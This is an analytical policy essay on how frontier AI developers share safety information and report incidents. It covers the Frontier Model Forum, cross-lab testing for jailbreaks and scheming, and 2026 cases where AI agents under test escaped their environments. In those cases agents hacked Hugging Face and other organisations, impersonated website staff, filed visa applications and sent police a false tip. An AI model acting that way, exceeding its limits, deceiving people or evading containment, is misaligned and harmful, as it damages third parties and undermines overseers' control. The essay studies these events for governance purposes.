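Before the agreement, the Forum helped to alert researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several ways of getting past safeguards and when OpenAI published reports on people misusing its models. This probably saved the researchers some time, but the information was already public. The agreement matters more for findings that a company would not publish.

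Members of the Frontier Model Forum may use shared information only for a fixed list of purposes, such as improving safeguards, designing safety tests and detecting attacks, according to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). A company could therefore use a rival's report to fix its own model, but presumably not to win the rival's customers. The Forum also designed its legal and technical arrangements to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law.

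Some legal doubt remained more than a year later. In June 2026, the Forum's executive director told a House subcommittee that companies needed clearer guidance on what they could share under antitrust and export-control law (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). He also wanted the government to explain when the public could obtain information that companies had volunteered to an agency. The antitrust exemption in the 2015 cybersecurity act covers cyber threats, but probably not a finding that a model can help someone make a biological weapon.

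In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of prompts that defeat safeguards, and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop test datasets and guidance for handling biology and cybersecurity requests that could serve legitimate or harmful purposes.

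The update gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell whether all six companies contributed or one supplied nearly everything, as happened with the federal exchange for cyber-threat indicators. None of the Forum's public accounts of the agreement mentions a minimum contribution or a penalty for not contributing. Reciprocity may work well informally, but there is no public evidence either way. The Forum could publish the number of items in each category, and how many members contributed at least one, without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

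Its claim that sharing led to "concrete safety and security improvements" is similarly hard to check, but it is plausible because members can test within hours whether an attack that a rival has shared works on their own models.

The Forum plans to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. A club would naturally start with them because a company like xAI would have findings to offer in return. A small developer or a university that releases models may need the information more but have little to trade. The Forum could release fixes and test datasets for them instead of the attacks. It also plans to share some tools more widely, including ones too sensitive to publish.

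### Sharing, reporting and responding

In May 2026 the Forum argued that people often confuse information sharing with incident reporting and incident response, and that each needs its own design. Sharing is continuous and goes in several directions. Reporting follows a particular event and usually goes only from a company to an authority. Response means containing the incident and recovering from it while it is still happening.

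In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the British government, found that agents in one of its tests had gone beyond their permitted limits. OpenAI (2026) reports that AISI noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the activity within about an hour. AISI told OpenAI, one of whose models was involved, on 3 August, and the incident became public the next day. A rule requiring a full explanation within the first hour would have distracted the people stopping the agents. But if AISI had only contained the activity, OpenAI would not have known what its model had done.

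The Forum also warns against deadlines so short that a company must report an incident before it understands the cause. A short first report followed by a fuller one, as in the draft rules for SAFE, would largely solve this problem. There is also no agreed method for finding the cause. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that a draft of the EU's code of practice required companies to analyse root causes, although the EU had not described how to do so.

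The Forum's most important recommendation for participation is that sharing information with other companies should not by itself create a duty to report it to a regulator. If it did, companies would limit what they shared. This concern is reasonable, but the Forum also has an interest in keeping its own channel free of legal duties. A badly written exemption could let a company tell its rivals about a serious incident and then argue that the regulator had no right to know.

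A law could avoid both problems by basing the duty to report on the event itself. A developer whose agent broke into a hospital's servers would have to report the break-in whether or not it had told the Forum. A developer that found a flaw in its own tests, with no reportable harm, could tell the Forum without creating any new duty.

### Cooperation against model copying

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also used the Forum to protect themselves from competitors. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three were sharing information to detect Chinese companies that copy their models. In this practice, known as adversarial distillation, a company sends a model many prompts and trains its own model on the answers, in breach of the developer's terms of service.

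Contributing is much more attractive here than in the example of the six flaws. A report about a copying campaign describes someone else's conduct, so it might cost the sender only 0.5. If Google uses the report to block the copier, OpenAI faces one fewer cheap competitor, which might be worth 1. OpenAI would then gain 0.5 by sharing, even if Google never sent anything back. If OpenAI only blocked the copier itself, it would achieve less, because the copier could turn to Gemini and still produce a model that competes with ChatGPT.

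The cooperation therefore shows that these rivals can set up a working channel when they want to, but it is weak evidence that they would use that channel to describe their own failures.

Copying raises a safety problem as well as a commercial one. Meserole argued that distillation transfers a model's abilities without its safeguards, and that anyone can misuse the copy once its developer releases it openly. This argument also matters under the Forum's rules, which restrict members to safety and security uses. It is unclear whether the three companies treat the work as part of the 2025 agreement. Rivals also take a greater antitrust risk when they act together against another competitor than when they compare software flaws, and Meserole singled out distillation as an area where guidance would be especially valuable.

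### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, and they published the results in August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested OpenAI models including o3. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards on their models that would have interfered with the tests. Neither could easily free-ride on the arrangement, since each gave the other access to its models in return for the same, but the published results were a public good that other developers could use without taking part.

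OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, slightly better than o3. They were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting attempts to get around their safeguards, though they matched o3 in one scenario after researchers corrected the automatic grader's mistakes. On factual questions designed to make models invent answers, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70%. The OpenAI models declined less often but invented more answers. In tests for scheming, o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates of scheming.

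VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reports that both companies found that models that reason at length before answering generally resisted misuse better than ordinary chat models such as GPT-4.1. There were exceptions, and in one of OpenAI's scenarios, the Claude models did better with reasoning turned off.

These results are a poor basis for ranking the two companies. For one set of tests, OpenAI's staff searched for conversations that led particular OpenAI models to disobey their instructions, then replayed those conversations to Claude. A model will usually do better against attacks designed for a different model, so Claude's lead may partly reflect how OpenAI built the test. OpenAI warned against direct comparisons and noted that the scenarios were deliberately difficult.

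The exercise gave OpenAI and Anthropic an outside check on their models. OpenAI said it was already working on most of the weaknesses Anthropic found, such as excessive flattery and willingness to help with misuse. Anthropic also tested less familiar situations, including whistleblowing. However, the exercise covered only models that the public could already use, so any serious flaw it found would have come to light after release.

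OpenAI called the joint testing a pilot and wrote that standard testing tools would make future rounds easier. Neither company seems to have announced a second round, and it is unclear whether any other developer has joined. Costs would rise quickly with more developers, because two companies that test each other need two sets of tests, but six would need 30 (each testing the other five). A single outside tester could cover all six with six sets, and none would have to show an unreleased model to a rival.

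### Government testing before release

The US and UK governments both run such a tester. The US centre signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, and Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the administration also renegotiated the two earlier agreements to match its own priorities. xAI accepts government testing but is not in the Forum, while Forum members Amazon and Meta were not among the five companies with agreements.

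Testers need access to more than the version of a model that customers use. For its July tests, the UK institute had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol without the classifiers that normally detect and block hacking requests. Testing with the classifiers on would have shown how well OpenAI's protection worked, but not what the model could do if someone got past it. UK AISI (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 78 of the 122 runs in that evaluation. Agents went beyond the test's limits in 10 runs.

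Developers can't safely give this kind of access to anyone who asks, so they have good reason to rely on a few trusted testers. The July incident also shows that even a government institute can lose control of a test. OpenAI responded by reviewing how it and outside testers agree on internet access, monitoring and emergency stops. It did not announce any plan to withdraw from testing.

The US centre's problems are political. It was first called the AI Safety Institute, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios,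 the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

An Associated Press report in November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), describes critics' fears that political appointees could alter or suppress test results to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. It needs the money, because its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of the UK institute's. It has had no permanent director since the last one resigned after a few months.

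By August the centre had stopped publishing its findings, and Congress was asking why. Gizmodo's *White House defangs AI testing unit at the worst possible time* reports that officials expected the centre to keep testing models internally. A developer might still learn about faults in its own model, but other developers and the public would not hear about them.

Keeping test results secret could encourage developers to take part, since a bad result would not embarrass them. But a careful developer could not use a good result to win customers, so it would have less reason to accept stricter tests than its rivals. The nuclear industry's institute also kept its grades from the public, but the industry's insurer acted on them. A bad result at the US centre may have consequences too, since the Trump administration reportedly blocks some releases. However, outsiders can't tell whether it does so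 for safety reasons.

The halt to publication is probably more damaging than the new reporting line. If the centre published its methods and results, independent researchers could at least check whether similar models got similar treatment. Without publication, even an honest centre would struggle to show its independence. Because participation is voluntary, a developer that suspected political interference could stop providing its unreleased models.

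### Flaw reports from outside researchers

Independent researchers also find flaws, often without any agreement with the developer. Longpre and Appel propose a central body that would pass each report to every affected company. This would help developers outside the Forum most. If a researcher warned only one Forum member about a shared flaw, the other members might hear of it through the Forum, but a developer outside it would not.

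These researchers need a different legal protection from the safe harbour that developers want, because they may need protection from the developer itself, especially if its terms of service forbid attempts to defeat the safeguards. Each developer could promise not to sue or ban researchers who follow agreed rules, without waiting for its rivals. This promise would burden the developer far less than opening its own incident records to plaintiffs.

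Researchers have less reason to free-ride than companies do, because finding a flaw can earn them a reputation or a reward. But they are tempted to publish too early, so the central body would need to agree on a deadline for developers to fix the flaw, after which the researcher could publish. This would work less well for open-weight models, because a developer can fix the next version but not the copies that people have already downloaded.

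### Epoch AI's proposed standards

Testing can also harm organisations that never agreed to take part. In October 2026, the testing firm Trajectory Labs gave AI agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents looked for answers on the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation that publishes data on AI progress. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) reports three events in which the agents probed the site and impersonated its staff. The agents did not access any private data.

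Both organisations published accounts in November, although no law required them to. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, describes the three minimum standards Epoch proposed for testing firms: informed consent before a test, active monitoring during it and full reporting afterwards.

Consent would be hardest to apply when an agent chooses websites for itself, because a firm can't ask permission from every owner whose site the agent might use. When Trajectory moved its agents to a local copy of Epoch's site, they returned to the real one twice. Testers would therefore need to block every site whose owner had not agreed. Monitoring also needs more than one responsible person, since Trajectory's account describes a gap in oversight while a manager was on medical leave.

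Neely thinks each organisation published partly because it knew the other would. He concedes that two reports are weak evidence for a general rule, and the explanation applies only where someone outside the testing firm can see what happened.

A few testing firms work for several of the largest developers, which makes common standards more valuable. Models from both OpenAI and Anthropic got into real websites during separate tests with one such firm, Irregular, according to OpenAI and the AI Incident Database's *AI evaluation organizations*. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that in one case its engineers invented a company name for a practice target without realising that it matched a real web address. Correcting that mistake at Irregular protects the tests of every developer it serves.

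Irregular is preparing a paper on running such tests safely, and OpenAI has promised to help. If testing firms were slow to adopt the resulting standards, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could each require consent, monitoring and reporting in their contracts without waiting for all the firms to agree. A firm that refused would lose access to the models it is paid to test.

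## AI agent incidents in 2026 and the turn towards required reporting

In 2026, developers took between a week and several months to discover what their agents had done to other organisations' systems. Contract terms for testers can't make anyone report an incident before someone notices it. Developers also had few clear legal duties to report what they found. By October the White House was calling disclosure an obligation, but it named no penalty for failing to disclose.

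### How the Hugging Face attack became public

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* dates the attack to 11 July. Hugging Face stopped the attack and was the first to publish anything about it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), posted on 16 July, attributed the whole attack to an autonomous AI agent. By then, the company had told law enforcement but did not know which model was involved or who was running it.

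*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives the dates of events as OpenAI described them at a security conference in August. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July to ask about the attack, also unaware that OpenAI's own agents were responsible. On 19 July it began investigating a break-in on its own network. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials found in the investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them, and OpenAI realised that the two break-ins were the same incident.

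OpenAI published its account the next day, 21 July, writing that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally (OpenAI, 2026). That description fits the activity on OpenAI's own network, but by its later account the company needed the victim's reply to connect this activity with Hugging Face. Law enforcement had received a report of the attack at least five days before OpenAI published its account. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

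Agents first gained indirect access to the internet on 26 May, and on 4 July their activity caused an outage on one of OpenAI's internal servers. OpenAI cut off their access, fixed the flaw they had used and reported it to the software's maker. Four days later the agents found another way to communicate with each other, and within a week of the outage they were attacking Hugging Face. With a public warning on 4 July, other labs could have started checking their test environments more than two weeks sooner, though it might not have protected Hugging Face, whose own systems had different flaws.

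### Five incidents and their dates

Anthropic's models were involved in several of the other incidents. In July the company disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations during hacking tests, the earliest in April. In October it reported the visa applications and a false tip about an unsolved murder. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), a model was running a test on randomly chosen websites when it reached a page where the public can send information to detectives, and it posed as someone who might know about the case.

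The Australian incident involved a government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached the portal in June and that the government did not hear of it until September. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) adds that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach, which puts the discovery in about August, and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation.

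| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found it | When it told the victim | When it became public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Hugging Face (OpenAI)** | Weekend of 11 July | 19–20 July | 20 July | 16 July, by Hugging Face; 21 July, by OpenAI |
| **Three organisations (Anthropic)** | From April | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July, by Anthropic |
| **Medicare portal (OpenAI)** | June | About August | September | By 23 September, in press reports |
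| **False murder tip (Anthropic)** | July | Late September | Early October | 9 October, by police and Anthropic |
| **Visa applications (Anthropic)** | May and August | Late September | 8 October | 9 October, by a State Department official |

For the last row, Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, got the details of the visa applications from the State Department. Anthropic published its own report that evening, but gave details about only one of the government agencies involved, the Philadelphia police.

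Google's case is the least well documented. Its Gemini model hacked three companies while an outside lab was testing it. According to Fischer and Presta, Google took nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when the Wall Street Journal asked for comment. It is unclear whether Google would have disclosed the incident otherwise.

In most of these cases, finding the incident took much longer than reporting it. The Philadelphia police complained of a delay of about two months, but Hoefer notes that Anthropic detected the tip only in late September, so it was unaware of the problem for most of that time. A legal deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would not have shortened this part of the delay.

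A 72-hour deadline could still have sped up reporting once the incidents were discovered. Anthropic took about three days to tell the organisations it had broken into, but two other notifications would have missed the deadline. Anthropic took at least a week to tell the State Department about the visa applications, and OpenAI took a month to tell Australia.

### Did one disclosure lead to others?

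OpenAI's disclosure led at least one rival, Anthropic, to search its own logs. Anthropic started its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's post, and had identified all three break-ins by the next day. Two of the victims had not noticed anything, and Anthropic had not yet been able to reach the third when it published. Without the search, these incidents might well have stayed hidden.

The disclosure that OpenAI's models had escaped from a sealed environment also persuaded Anthropic to strengthen its own, according to the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic paused some tests and built a system that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. It then asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to adopt similar precautions.

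There is less evidence that OpenAI's disclosure influenced anyone else. Google's one known disclosure followed a journalist's question. OpenAI did widen its own search, and on 28 July it reported that its models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face incident, and a few more accounts in other tests.

A company prompted to search by a rival's incident also tends to look for the same kind of incident. Anthropic's July review covered hacking tests in which a model might have reached the internet. The false murder tip and the May visa application came from tests of ordinary web use, which is probably why the review missed them.

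### OpenAI's disclosure targets

In early September OpenAI confirmed its role in another incident, in which agents had filled a German wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that the company's leaders had known for weeks and said nothing. OpenAI said it was "past time" to define standards for disclosing such behaviour, and set itself disclosure targets that month.

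By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). The public was learning of many incidents three to five months after they happened. This delay may reflect a backlog that OpenAI had only just begun to clear, so the delay on incidents from 2027 would be a fairer test of the targets.

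Outsiders can measure a company against a target it sets for itself, but the company still decides which events count and faces no penalty for missing the target. OpenAI's targets do not seem to have become an industry standard. Anthropic's August rules for outside testers cover isolation, checks before a test, clear limits and live monitoring, but include no deadline for disclosure. Fischer and Presta wrote in an article at the end of November that companies still decided for themselves how, when and what to report. The draft rules for SAFE would give developers common deadlines, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not joined the alliance behind them.

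### Why US law required so little

*Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) found no general federal duty for developers to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models. Several older laws apply if an incident causes a particular kind of harm. A public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people whose personal information is exposed in a breach. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misleads consumers by hiding known dangers.

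These laws did not cover most of the 2026 incidents. Most of the reported break-ins did not expose personal data, and a break-in at a small company may be too minor to matter to a large developer's investors. A company that finds alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to tell anyone if the behaviour caused no such harm.

California's Senate Bill 53, which was written for AI, gives frontier developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours from discovery if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Each violation can cost up to $1 million. However, a loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if the deception happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

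GovAI reports that California officials judged the Hugging Face breach to fall below the threshold for mandatory reporting. The state still sued OpenAI over the breach in November. A developer can therefore be sued over an incident it had no duty to report, which gives its lawyers a reason to advise against disclosing the next one.

Fischer and Presta write that developers mostly bear no responsibility when their agents hack someone, because the main federal hacking law requires proof of intent. This is reasonable for criminal charges under that law, but it understates developers' overall legal risk, given the civil suits against OpenAI. Merken and Scarcella also suggest that prosecutors could use existing fraud and hacking laws by arguing that a company recklessly or knowingly allowed the misconduct.

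### The EU's disputed definition

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. OpenAI notified the office of the Hugging Face breach, but the office judged the information insufficient and had opened an investigation by mid-October. The investigation was the first real test of how the office enforces these rules.

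It is still unclear whether OpenAI had to notify the office. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights and serious harm to property. The breach arguably caused none of these. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding. The wiki incident is even harder to classify. The code of practice that OpenAI signed has separate deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, and a wiki full of agents is not clearly either.

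If the breach was a serious incident, the AI Office is enforcing a duty that OpenAI had performed badly. If it wasn't, OpenAI reported it voluntarily and was investigated in response, which may make other developers hesitate to send the office reports they aren't sure are required. The EU could remove the doubt by amending the definition of a serious incident to include unauthorised access by an AI agent, even if it causes no further harm.

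### New York, Illinois and GovAI's seven recommendations

Two more state laws, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315, take effect at the beginning of 2027. They set a shorter reporting deadline than California's SB 53, at 72 hours, but use essentially the same definition of an incident. Fischer and Presta judge that no escape by an AI agent has yet clearly met that definition. If the 2026 incidents happened again in 2027, the new laws would therefore probably require no more reports than SB 53 did.

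GovAI's September 2026 brief proposes changes to both the US state laws and the EU rules. The right-hand column of the table matches each of the brief's seven recommendations with an event from 2026.

| GovAI's recommendation | A relevant case from 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Require reports of near misses | Anthropic had no clear duty to report the visa applications, which did no lasting damage |
| Cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use | Agents reached Hugging Face, the police website and the visa form during tests |
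| Require independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses | Outside groups investigated the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI agreed to it |
| Make it easier to trace an agent to its developer | Hugging Face published its account without knowing whose agents had attacked it |
| Specify which data developers must preserve | Anthropic could search for old incidents because it had kept its test records |
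| Try out safe harbours for early, candid reports | OpenAI's admission that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times became evidence in California's complaint |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons | Anthropic chose its own fixes, and nobody was obliged to check them |

The second recommendation would probably add the most reports. Developers remove some safeguards during tests, so an agent is more likely to misbehave in a test than in a product that customers use.

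Better tracing would help shorten the long delays in discovery. If Hugging Face could have identified the agents as OpenAI's when it detected them, it could have told OpenAI days earlier. Tracing would also make it harder for a developer to keep an incident quiet, because the victim would know whom to blame. However, an agent built to hide its origin would presumably not carry an identifying mark, so tracing would work best for accidents.

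Independent investigation is the most expensive of the seven. OpenAI invited the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research to assess how its models had behaved. GovAI says the voluntary investigations produced concrete lessons, but their limited scope left important questions unanswered. A law would have to specify which incidents are serious enough to justify an investigation and who decides its scope.

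### "Not optional", but no penalty

The White House's Super Intelligence Force, the AI task force chaired by Jay Clayton, responded to Anthropic's report on 9 October, the day it came out. It said that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm, and called this process "not optional" and "a critical national security obligation". The requirement applied to all AI companies, but Curi and colleagues point out that the task force did not explain in its statement how the government would enforce it or what would happen to a company that failed to disclose an incident.

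The statement also didn't define an incident or cite a law giving the task force power to require reports. It mentioned a memorandum of understanding with the leading labs, presumably the September accord, which has no legal force. A developer might therefore break no law by ignoring the statement, but it might hesitate to ignore it because the administration reportedly blocks some model releases.

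The task force held its first formal meeting on 15 October. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reports that it adopted a charter, which started a 120-day work period ending around mid-February 2027. It also commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's council of science advisers. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, took charge of designing a process for labs to report breaches, hacks and other incidents.

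Congress could supply the missing legal force. One federal bill would require developers to report dangerous AI behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight, before it causes harm. Senators are also considering a duty of care that would let the commerce secretary ask companies for evidence that they are taking precautions. Neither proposal had become law when Merken and Scarcella wrote in September.

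### Control incidents and near misses

The day after the meeting, the federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). Its ten voluntary practices for companies cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. The last three practices are coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly.

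A "control incident" is an event in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set on the task, or the measures that keep humans in charge. "Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take them. A "control near-miss" is an event that did not become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

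These definitions are based on loss of control, whereas California's and the EU's are based mostly on harm. The visa applications caused no harm, so they were a near miss in the ordinary sense. Under the federal definition they look like a full control incident, because the model left its practice copy and used a live government form. The outage at OpenAI on 4 July would probably count too, since an incident doesn't have to affect anyone outside the company. If these definitions had been part of a reporting law, OpenAI might have had to report its agents' behaviour a week before the agents reached Hugging Face.

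Other cases are less clear. An agent that obeys a malicious instruction hidden in a web page is not the main cause of a control incident, because an attacker directed it. Anthropic had told its Claude models to break into a target, told them wrongly that they had no internet access, and set no limits on where they could look. The company considers the resulting break-ins closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's values. They probably still qualify as control incidents, because the federal definition includes implicit limits and no tester intends its model to attack a stranger's servers, though a lawyer could argue that the models did as they were told.

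The definition of a near-miss could produce a very large number of reports. NIST, NSA and CISA advise companies to expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses frequently. If a lab's monitoring system blocks hundreds of attempted escapes in a week, each might count as a near-miss. The agencies ask companies to score how severe events are but leave a common scale for future work. Until a common scale exists, a careful lab could send the government far more reports than a careless lab and look more dangerous.

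### What is binding in December 2026

| Rule | Status on 5 December 2026 | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **EU AI Act** | Binding | "Serious incidents", without undue delay; whether a break-in counts is disputed |
| **California's SB 53** | Binding | "Critical safety incidents", within 15 days or 24 hours |
| **US securities rules** | Binding on public companies | Cybersecurity incidents that matter to investors |
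| **State data-breach laws** | Binding | Exposure of certain personal information |
| **New York and Illinois laws** | In force from the beginning of 2027 | Much the same incidents as SB 53, within 72 hours |
| **White House statement** | Described as an obligation, with no penalty named | Any incident involving a company's models, immediately |
| **Federal key practices** | Voluntary | Control incidents and near-misses |

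The rules that cover the most incidents therefore have the least legal force. If a developer's agent enters a stranger's server without hurting anyone or exposing personal data, the developer has no clear duty to report it under US law, and whether EU law requires a report is disputed. However, a federal definition covers the event, government channels exist for reporting it, and the White House has publicly demanded that developers use them.

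### Does relief encourage candour or excuse negligence?

In November, federal policy moved towards protecting firms that report, with advice that agencies limit penalties for them. The advice does not bind the agencies and can't stop states or private plaintiffs from suing, but it does support giving companies credit for reporting their own failures.

Supporters of relief argue that the most useful reports carry the most legal risk for the companies that write them. Hoefer points out that a candid report may state exactly what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. Engineers at other labs need those details, but plaintiffs and prosecutors could use them too. Without protection, a company has a reason to send a report that satisfies the rule but contains nothing useful. The October statement may also have discouraged developers from reporting,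 because the company publicly rebuked had reported itself.

The Philadelphia police complained that Anthropic's report was late, and the AI Office found OpenAI's incomplete. Neither objected to the companies' candour, so prompt and full reports might have avoided both complaints without any promise of relief.

Critics of relief can also point to what the developers have admitted. Anthropic concedes that carefully checking internet access before its tests and monitoring them live would have helped to reveal the problem sooner. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face a week after the company had dealt with an outage they had caused. If a prompt report were enough to earn relief, a developer could save money on monitoring, let its agents interfere with other people's systems and then avoid a penalty by reporting the incident. Its report could count as prompt even if it had missed the incident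 for months, provided that it reported soon after finding it.

The FAA partly solves this problem in aviation by starting its ten-day reporting period when the pilot noticed the mistake or should have noticed it. A similar rule for AI would start the period when a company with reasonable monitoring would have found the incident. Anthropic might then have qualified in the case of the August visa applications, which it found within two months, but probably not in the case of a break-in that it missed from April to July. Regulators would first have to define reasonable monitoring, and they could start from the federal practices.

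An agency could also limit relief by agreeing not to use a company's own report against it, while still penalising poor controls that the agency proved with other evidence, as CISA's cyber reporting law would allow. This seems better for serious incidents because companies would still have a reason to prevent them. Waiving the penalty altogether would do little harm for near misses, where nobody needs compensation and the public mainly stands to gain information.

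## Conditional commitments, legal threats and mandates: when each is enough

Protection for candid reports is most valuable where the law also penalizes failure to report, but a government can try gentler methods before it passes such a law. Companies can make commitments that bind them only if their rivals sign too. They may also accept a voluntary agreement because they expect legislators to impose something worse otherwise.

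### Promises that wait for other firms

In the six-firm game, each firm gains 5 if at least four join, and joining costs 1.5. If signing creates no duties until four firms have signed, a firm risks nothing by signing first, because it pays only if the scheme goes ahead. But two firms can still stay outside and gain 5 each, while each member nets 3.5.

If the duties start only when all six firms have signed, no firm can free-ride. Each gets 3.5 if everyone signs and nothing if it refuses. However, any one firm can block the scheme. The table assumes that each firm has a 5% chance of refusing for an unrelated reason, such as a takeover, and signs otherwise.

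| Signatures needed | Chance that the scheme starts | Firms that could free-ride |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 99.8% | 2 |
| 5 | 96.7% | 1 |
| 6 | 73.5% | 0 |

Five looks like a sensible minimum here. A compute register might need all six, because a single absentee can defeat it.

Governments used a minimum participation rule in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty to phase down chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The treaty could take effect only once at least 11 parties had ratified it and those parties accounted for at least two-thirds of estimated world consumption of the chemicals in 1986. It met both conditions in time to take effect on 1 January 1989, as planned.

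The Montreal Protocol's consumption test mattered more than the number of countries required, since 11 small countries could have ratified the treaty without doing much for the ozone layer. An AI agreement could similarly require its signatories to account for a minimum share of usage. Suppose four developers have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of all usage, and the agreement needs three signatories with at least 75% between them. No group can reach 75% without both of the largest two. The rule therefore ensures that the agreement covers most usage if it takes effect, but it gives each of those two a veto.

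### Why such agreements tend to stay small or shallow

A minimum participation rule determines when duties begin, but members may later want to leave. The economist Scott Barrett studied this problem in "Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements" (1994). A treaty is self-enforcing if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining, so it survives without an authority to punish countries.

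A six-firm version of his model shows the difficulty. Each firm chooses how much effort to put into monitoring. Each unit of effort is worth 1 to each of the six firms, and putting in *q* units costs a firm *q*²/2. A firm acting alone puts in 1 unit, because any more would cost it more than it gained. Members of a group also count the benefit to each other, so in a group of three each puts in 3 units.

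| Members | Effort by each member | Payoff to a member | Payoff to an outsider |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | – | 5.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 7.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 10 | 17.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 13.5 | 25.5 |
| 6 | 6 | 18 | – |

All six firms would be better off in a full group than with no agreement. But a firm that leaves the full group raises its payoff from 18 to 25.5, and members of a group of five or four would also gain by leaving. In a group of three, a member gets 7.5 whether it stays or leaves, so the group can hold together. With these costs and benefits, three is the largest stable group even if there are 100 firms.

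A less demanding agreement can keep more firms in. Suppose members make half the effort that would be best for the group, so six members make 3 units each and get a payoff of 13.5 each. If one left, the other five would cut their effort to 2.5 units each and the leaver would get 13, so no firm gains by leaving. Total effort is then 18 units, compared with 12 when three firms make an ambitious agreement and the others do the minimum. Barrett reached a similar conclusion in later work on broad but shallow treaties. The Seoul commitments look like an example, since 20 companies signed a text that let each one decide what level of risk was intolerable.

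The Montreal Protocol achieved both wide participation and deep cuts in the chemicals it controls, and Barrett gives much of the credit to its trade rules. Members had to stop importing those chemicals from countries outside the treaty, so staying out meant losing customers. Richer members also paid poorer ones to comply. Governments could put pressure similar to the trade rules on AI developers by buying only from those that belong to a monitoring scheme.

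Without such a penalty, conditional commitments are probably enough only where firms want the scheme, mainly fear acting alone, and can see whether the others are complying. The clauses about rivals in developers' safety policies are different because they loosen existing commitments and don't bring new ones into force.

### Agreements made under threat

If firms would rather free-ride, a government can threaten to regulate them. Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli modelled this in "Voluntary Environmental Agreements: Good or Bad News for Environmental Protection?" (1998). A regulator offers a polluting firm a voluntary agreement, and if they can't agree, the legislature may impose a law. The firm accepts any agreement that costs it less than the cost of the law multiplied by the probability that the law passes.

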